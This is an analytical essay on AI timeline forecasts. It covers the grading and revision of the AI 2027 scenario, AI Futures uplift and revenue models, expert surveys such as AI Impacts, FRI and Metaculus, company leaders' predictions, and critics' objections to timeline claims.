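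titotal claimed no expertise in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines of code, which someone used to computer modelling could check. Another writer had already tried. The author of *The practical value of flawed models* had found the shrinking doublings suspicious and set their probability to roughly zero, yet had missed several of the other problems that titotal found. Changing a model's settings does not test its structure.

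Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors, and the forecasters released an updated model on 8 June. titotal thought the update addressed some of the objections but not most of them.

The forecasters argued that a flawed model was still worth publishing if it was the least bad one available, because readers could see where the estimates came from and criticise or improve them. This is a good argument for publishing the model, but it gives no reason to believe the date. The popular story also reached far more readers than the technical supplement did.

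titotal had a point about the graphs. In a reply on *tdko’s Shortform*, an online discussion thread, one of the forecasters apologised because a curve they had published was a simplified version of their model, and accepted that people could fairly judge them by it. The model also had a bug in the way it calculated the research speed-up.

Publishing the wrong curve made the forecast look less accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that METR's 80% horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the actual model that matched the scenario.

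### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the rest of the scenario's predictions for 2025. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they concluded that, overall, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
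| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI's later audit suggests that about 16% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions. If so, a model that had not seen the answers would have struggled to reach 85%.

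Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions to get an overall grade between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse measure.

The forecast did worst on AI's uplift to software research, the measure closest to the mechanism that drives the scenario. The forecasters scored this uplift at only 17% of the predicted figure, mainly, they said, because they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before the scenario began. A scenario can predict revenue and computing power well and still be wrong about whether AI speeds up AI research.

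To turn a grade into a date, the forecasters stretched the scenario's calendar:

real date = April 2025 + months in the scenario / pace

In the story, AI goes from automating coding at the start of 2027 to superintelligence at the end of that year, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

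This method is much less sensitive than the shrinking curve. Raising the pace from 60% to 75% brings automated coding forward by seven months, from early 2028 to mid-2027. However, it assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of progress. Most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027, so a good match with 2025 is weak evidence that the acceleration will happen.

The written descriptions of 2025 held up better than the numbers, but later descriptions held up less well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters judged the early 2026 chapter on automated coding very accurate. They considered the next chapter more of a miss because it described China's government consolidating the country's AI projects, and they saw no sign of that.

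### Into the 2030s and back

The first large revision moved the dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) replaced the superhuman coder milestone with a slightly less demanding one, the automated coder, and put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), 一色, the editor of a Japanese technology site, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

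Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his prediction was now around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In the same month, tportal, a Croatian news site relaying The Guardian, quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

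Much of the delay came from a change in the model rather than from slow progress. The forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. 一色 gives another explanation, that the new model accounted for limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

The new model's forecast was still sensitive to the assumption about shrinking doublings. When one reader turned it off, so that horizons grew exponentially with training compute, the forecast arrival of the automated coder was delayed until 2042.

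In spring 2026 the evidence began to point toward shorter timelines. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) took the jump as a possible sign that horizons were now doubling every month. That doubling time was an optimistic reading of one new model, but with it and otherwise default settings, the AI Futures Model put the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in January 2027, years earlier than before. The post also started its own extrapolation from a horizon of 87 hours, well above even the top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

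The forecasters did not go that far, but their April update did move their dates earlier. By August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from 2029 to November 2027, and Lifland's from the early 2030s to January 2030. They described the changes since April as slight.

### Uplift and revenue

In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also tried to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether a finite one would be enough. They also noted that forecasters who disagree about shrinking doubling times get vastly different dates. They therefore added two other measures: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and how much revenue the leading company earns.

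Uplift was their favourite. No help from AI means an uplift of 1, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is the uplift now and *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would bring. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

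The threshold matters less here than the current uplift does:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Milestone at 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Uplift now 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.04, close to Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo took the lower bound from METR's follow-up trial with programmers and, like METR, considered it too low. The survey figure is probably too high. Anthropic's staff had estimated their uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

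They found that the leading company's annualised revenue had risen tenfold with every 15 points on the ECI. They then had to guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also rise without the AI getting better, when a company uses more of its compute to serve customers or raises its margins.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing values, though Lifland had seen those from the simple uplift model. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same people choose the inputs to all of them.

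The forecasters published wide ranges around their medians, all conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. They admitted that they had not made this condition clear before, so some of the earlier dates may not be strictly comparable.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
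| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland had set his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes that nobody had found yet. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. He thought the later date looked better in hindsight.

### Six routes to a superhuman AI researcher

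Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led the group to its boldest forecast. In the update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and dated the SAR in six ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
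| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method is the most informative for a sceptical reader because it requires no further acceleration. It reaches the SAR in 2027 if the recent pace continues. However, it depends on a scale for research taste that the forecasters built themselves, and on their estimate of where the SAR falls on it.

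Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if AI software can keep improving itself without more chips. Whether it can is one of the main points in dispute. The other methods all use figures from inside Anthropic, so a mistake in those figures could move several dates at once, and the six dates should not be counted as six independent confirmations.

The forecasters got the February 2027 date by keeping their existing model and discarding every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining runs, AI tends to have unusually good research taste already and progress tends to accelerate further, so the forecast dates are early. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because in most runs that reach 1.7 in November, the speed-up has been growing faster than a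 rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

The filter removes nearly all of the model's runs. Lifland and colleagues admit that in August even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Filtering is the right way to predict what comes next if reality is one of those rare runs, but if the model was wrong, they may be a poor guide too. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

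A forecaster who gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely under such a speed-up as under a smaller one to consider the two equally likely. Evidence 10 times as likely would raise the probability only to 29%. METR called its estimate of AI's share a guess, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But the 4% may have been too low. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's findings, thinks many people updated months later than they should have.

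The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted the 1.7 figure and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic probably expanded its compute for experiments faster than usual, since researchers who work faster can use more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

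He also doubts that AI speeds up researchers enough to explain the rest. To get a speed-up of about 1.6 from AI's labour alone, he had assumed that each researcher works seven times as fast. He now calculates that a company whose researchers were sped up that much would rather lose 98% of them than its best AI. When he applies the same method to OpenAI staff's answers about what they would give up, he gets a figure of only 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

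Tadepalli's other objection applies even if the 1.7 is right. METR studied AI research at one company, so its report cannot show how long it would take to get from an SAR to TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually every task. People who expect a long delay between the two usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. The forecasters' 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 depends on their assumption that the delay will be short.

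### Whether the dates followed the evidence

The headline dates went from 2027 to the early 2030s and back to 2027 in nineteen months. Part of this movement is an illusion, because the milestones changed:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder in 2029 | Automated coder in the early 2030s |
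| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | Automated coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

For most of this period, the forecasters' medians changed less than the headlines did. Lifland's stayed within a few years of 2030 until November, when his median for the SAR fell from about 2030 to 2027.

On a favourable reading, the forecasters did what forecasters should do. They said what they expected, measured how far off they were and moved their dates both earlier and later. Keeping the same date throughout would have meant ignoring evidence. Even Naam, who thinks their curves greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, describes the group and other forecasters as often "stunningly accurate".

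The less favourable reading is that the dates are so sensitive to the latest result that readers learn little from any one of them. The history of one assumption supports this. In December 2025 the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would help before it could automate coding, which contributed heavily to a delay of several years. Eleven months later, they concluded that AI was already helping far more than expected, and the delay disappeared. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. Careful forecasters will face this problem too, because it is a property of the curve.

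One test for overreaction is to add up the squared changes in a probability from the first forecast to the final outcome. If a forecaster uses evidence properly, the total will average *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. Lifland's August range gives roughly a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, which implies at most about 20% for an SAR, since an SAR is harder to achieve. For a starting probability of 20%, the expected total is 0.16. A move from 20% to 55%, the lowest plausible reading of "likely", accounts for 0.12 of that total in under three months.

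One large move does not prove overreaction, because METR's report may have been a real surprise. Showing that the group habitually overreacts would require many of its probabilities over time, including some for questions that have since been settled. The test also shows why a probability for a fixed milestone and date is more useful than a headline year. In August, Lifland already gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027. A reader who had planned for that possibility would have had less to change in November than one who had noticed only the median.

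## Citing surveys, forecasters and company leaders

Authors who have no room to argue for a date often cite someone else's. The result of a survey of thousands of researchers fits into one sentence, does not depend on the author's own choice of trend, and may reflect knowledge that nobody has written down. But the author also adopts the respondents' definitions and assumptions, and readers can't check the reasoning behind a median that combines hundreds of private judgements. By contrast, a reader who doubts the mid-2028 date that Chan and colleagues give for automated research projects can redo the extrapolation with a slower doubling time.

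An author who cites experts can also count the same evidence twice. If the author extends METR's trend to 2028 and adds that experts agree, some of those experts may have based their view on METR's chart. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. The methods differ, but the people who use them follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

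### Four rounds of one survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and reports the first three rounds of the survey. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives results from it.

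| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The newest row was 21 months old when it came out. Its respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone GPT-6 Astra.

In 2016, 21% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2024 the project sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, or 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less of a concern, but people with strong views about AI's future may still have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts also thinks the 2024 sample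 probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the median respondent's date. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose one respondent is sure that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2130. Their average stays at 50% from 2030 to 2130, so the published date would be 2030. If the first person becomes even slightly less sure, it jumps to 2130. Real answers are less extreme, but Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

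Other surveys use a less demanding milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Plotting its results between those from 2016 and 2022 would combine answers to two different questions.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The 69-year gap between the two dates from the 2023 survey is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations also came from the same population.

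Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

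Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". But in their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, and some respondents may have assumed the same.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what the respondents think 2048 will look like. Taken literally, their answers describe a world in which AI does everything better than people, including AI research, but still takes generations to become able to do every job. He suspects that they did not think about it very hard. If he is right, neither their date for AI outperforming people nor their date for AI doing every job deserves much weight, and citing only the first hides the gap between them, which is the best evidence of the problem.

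A smaller change of wording also moved the date. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the published date fell between 2022 and 2023. Wording does not explain that fall, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years.

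The answers to some questions vary less with wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023.

### The condition on 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a fixed panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this round, AGI meant a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

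The institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, assuming it happens, the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the unconditional chance is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% in about 2057. Authors who write that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 therefore put the date about seven years too early. Using 2050 to dismiss near-term preparation is also a mistake, because the same answers imply a 20% chance within 13 years.

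Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panelists would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert said 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. The two numbers can differ widely. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but no expert would expect most of the panel to choose it. After criticism, notably from titotal, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*. The original wording had already spread, for example to a December blog post by Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

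### Metaculus and dates that drift

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers at any time, so its dates are more current than a survey's. In late July 2026, the site listed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general" AI system, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues note that over the longer run such forecasts had shortened from about 50 years to about five.

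Between November 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later, while AI Futures moved its dates earlier during 2026. An author could cite either change as evidence of how informed opinion is changing.

They need not contradict each other, since an AI can become better at programming without meeting Metaculus's criteria, and the question can't resolve until someone has shown that a single system meets all of them. The median date can also move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening each month, the expected wait stays the same until it happens, so the median date moves eight months later every eight months. Only a larger shift would mean that forecasters had come to expect slower progress.

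### How well expert forecasts have done

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of old AI predictions is the classic warning about expert timelines. Shah and colleagues say that experts predicted no better than non-experts. Émile Torres, a critic of expert polls quoted in BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, makes the same point, citing research from 2012. This is a reason to doubt that a distant date is much more reliable because an expert gave it, but it is weaker evidence about whether today's experts can predict next year's models.

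Experts' recent forecasts of AI test results have often been too low. When the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which covered nearly all of the expected rise with more than seven months to go. Naam's November comparison uses 4 hours for the same model, which is above the median forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters and the public.

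The panel's longer forecast, a 50% chance that AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, looks even odder. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 implies a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's long-run trend, but a rise from 3.4 to eight hours by the middle of 2030 implies a doubling time of almost three years. The longer forecast therefore assumes progress at about a fifth of the recent pace, which a reader who sees only "2030" would not guess. The eight-hour question is somewhat harder because it includes longer tasks, and some experts may have expected a slowdown.

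Wladawsky-Berger also reports the panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The top quartile of experts gave this an 81% chance and the bottom quartile 30%. Claude's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis appears to have met the condition about 14 years before the deadline. One event cannot show that 30% was wrong, but it favours the top quartile's forecast by 81 to 30. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put about 73% of their trust in the more optimistic one.

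Experts have erred in the other direction too. AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in 2016 and again in later rounds, and for 15 of them the later dates were further off. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. Respondents apparently changed their minds much more about the distant future than about the steps towards it. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Superforecasters are, but many of them know less about AI, and their forecasts have also moved a long way. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, held before ChatGPT, their 50% date for AGI was 2081.

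### Dates from company leaders

Leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger says they predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, say the leaders expect it in one to four years.

Some of these people's predictions in neighbouring fields have been poor. From 2015 onwards, Elon Musk repeatedly predicted that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. The predicted date kept moving later as time passed, which is the pattern to look for in predictions about AGI.

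In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. Eighteen months later he wrote that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Critics say his predicted date stayed two or three years away. His defenders reply that holding a conversation and doing original science are different milestones, and the two predictions are indeed worded differently. The first may well have come true, since 2026 models can keep up such a conversation, but Amodei named no test that would settle it.

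Some predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. In 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean March 2030 (two thousand days) or mid-2038 (five thousand).

A company leader who is selling AI or raising money for it benefits from predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, because the prediction makes the product look more valuable and the investment more urgent. The prediction may still be right, but the leader might have made it whatever the evidence showed.

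### Whether insiders' confidence is evidence

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a post shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that many executives choose milder words for the press than they use in private.

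Insiders know things that outsiders don't. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was hard to see in public models but much clearer in unreleased ones. Large surveys probably include too few frontier researchers to reflect that knowledge. Someone who has just resigned also no longer draws a salary from the company, and companies don't usually market a product by warning that it might kill their customers.

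Sceptics reply that a product described as frightening can still sound powerful, and that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, so their confidence may predate anything they saw there. Insiders also misjudge things close to them. For example, the programmers in METR's first trial wrongly thought AI had sped them up.

The public also hears from an unusual subset of insiders. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, filmed 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published 12 of the interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.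 Academic polls have also had unrepresentative samples. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents to an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 were leading AI experts. The conference group were the most likely to respond.

A statement is stronger evidence the more likely the speaker was to make it if it were true than if it were false. If a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and a chief executive would predict it with 90% probability if it were coming and 80% if it weren't, the prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 22%. If the probabilities for a particular researcher are 50% and 10%, the estimate should rise to 56%. But AI companies employ thousands of people, and at least one would probably have resigned with a warning whether or not AGI was coming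 by 2030. That person's warning is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from a researcher chosen at random.

Insiders are most useful on what they have seen, such as how an unreleased model performs or how their own work has changed. They know more than outsiders about current capabilities, but they don't know how much more progress AGI will require.

Their dates also change as others repeat them. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

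### Citing expert opinion fairly

There are so many sources that an author can find one to support almost any date. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years. An author who favours urgent action could write that nearly half of AI researchers expect AGI by 2028 or think it is already here. An opponent could use the same poll to write that most researchers (52.4%) think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The opponent could also cite AI Impacts to say that researchers do not expect full automation until 2098. Each of these statements is accurate, but would mislead a reader who saw only that one.

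A fair citation of the newest large survey might read:

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 10% of those invited replied. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2042 for this question, but not until 2098 for a similar question about every occupation.

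A good citation includes who answered, when, what the question was and how much the answer depends on the question's wording. An author citing the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date would add the 80% figure and explain that it concerns agreement among the panel. For Metaculus, the day the author looked up the forecast matters as much as the forecast date. In each case, the citation should include the early and late ends of the range as well as the middle, and at least one credible source that disagrees. If the author's own argument already uses METR's trend, the citation should not present the experts as separate confirmation unless they had other reasons for their views.

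An author who cites a company leader should give the exact words and their date, what the company was selling or raising money for at the time, and how the leader's earlier predictions turned out.

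## Why critics call timeline claims speculative, and what is said in reply

Critics use "speculative" to make several different complaints. The Week reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who says that AGI already exists, has dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe a genre of "speculative non-fiction about AGI" in which writers promise that technology will completely transform society, the economy or politics. Neither remark identifies a faulty step in a forecast. More specific critics object to the milestone, the assumed effects, the technology, the reasoning, the evidence or the motives, and a good answer to one of these objections may not address the others.

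### The milestone has no agreed meaning

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field. Two of the problems they describe also affect timeline claims: people who use the term assume they agree on its meaning, and a claim about something unspecified cannot be refuted. They also think incentives shape the definitions. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A timeline based on that definition would forecast when OpenAI's systems could generate that much profit.

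One reply is to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this, and credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They still prefer many specific goals to a single one, and they think the word "AGI" has cultural associations that encourage hype however carefully someone defines it. They admit they can't rule out that better definitions could solve the problem.

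Their argument is about what researchers should aim for, so a forecaster can accept all of it and keep forecasting. A forecast can use a milestone that doesn't mention AGI, such as "AI that completes software tasks of one working month 80% of the time." The objection defeats a claim that gives a date for AGI without defining it, but it doesn't apply to a claim about a concrete test.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make a more radical objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They hold that AI cannot "surpass" human intelligence because human and machine abilities do not lie on a single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at some things any child can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single scale. It argues that obvious mistakes do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general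 intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of task does not show broad ability.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale with a joke from a 2017 paper, which uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a very long, thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

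This is a good defence of the word "superintelligence" but a weaker defence of a date, because AI would first have to pass through the range where the forecasters accept that comparisons with people are complicated. Two people could agree that AI was below human level in 2020 and far above it in 2040, and still disagree by ten years about when it reached that level.

### Ability does not bring impact

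In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a new species. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products and adopting them, and points to a "big gap between models and products".

"AI as Normal Technology" draws much of its evidence from cautious institutions. In a review it cites, the same researchers examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The paper also cites a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative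 AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In a well-known example, Geoffrey Hinton said about ten years ago that radiologists would soon lose their jobs. Forbes' *The Road to Superintelligence* (2025) reports that machines now read scans better than people can but have not replaced radiologists, who also discuss cases with colleagues and make decisions in a busy hospital. Marcus sees a similar pattern among employers who boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehire people.

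The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised tools, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institution. That figure counts any doctor who has used it at all, so it has the same weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor found in the 40% figure.

The forecasters' other, stronger reply is that their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that AI companies can use their own models as soon as the models work. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their argument is therefore compatible with AI automating AI research in 2027, but it contradicts the further claim that other industries will change soon afterwards.

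Critics offer one argument against fast progress itself, that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or institutions, and societies will limit the scale at which AI can run them. Developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades partly because they had to expand road tests cautiously. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data. This reply is reasonable for driving but weaker for medicine, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever designs it. The critics' argument therefore matters more for milestones like curing a disease than for ones like automating programming.

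### Current methods lack something essential

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and Gary Marcus are the best-known critics who think language models will not lead to human-level AI. Many researchers share their doubts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

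LeCun's predictions have a mixed record at best. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within just over a year, newly released models could answer such questions.

In 2023 he gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes an answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then

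chance that an answer of *n* pieces is correct = (1 − *e*)^*n*

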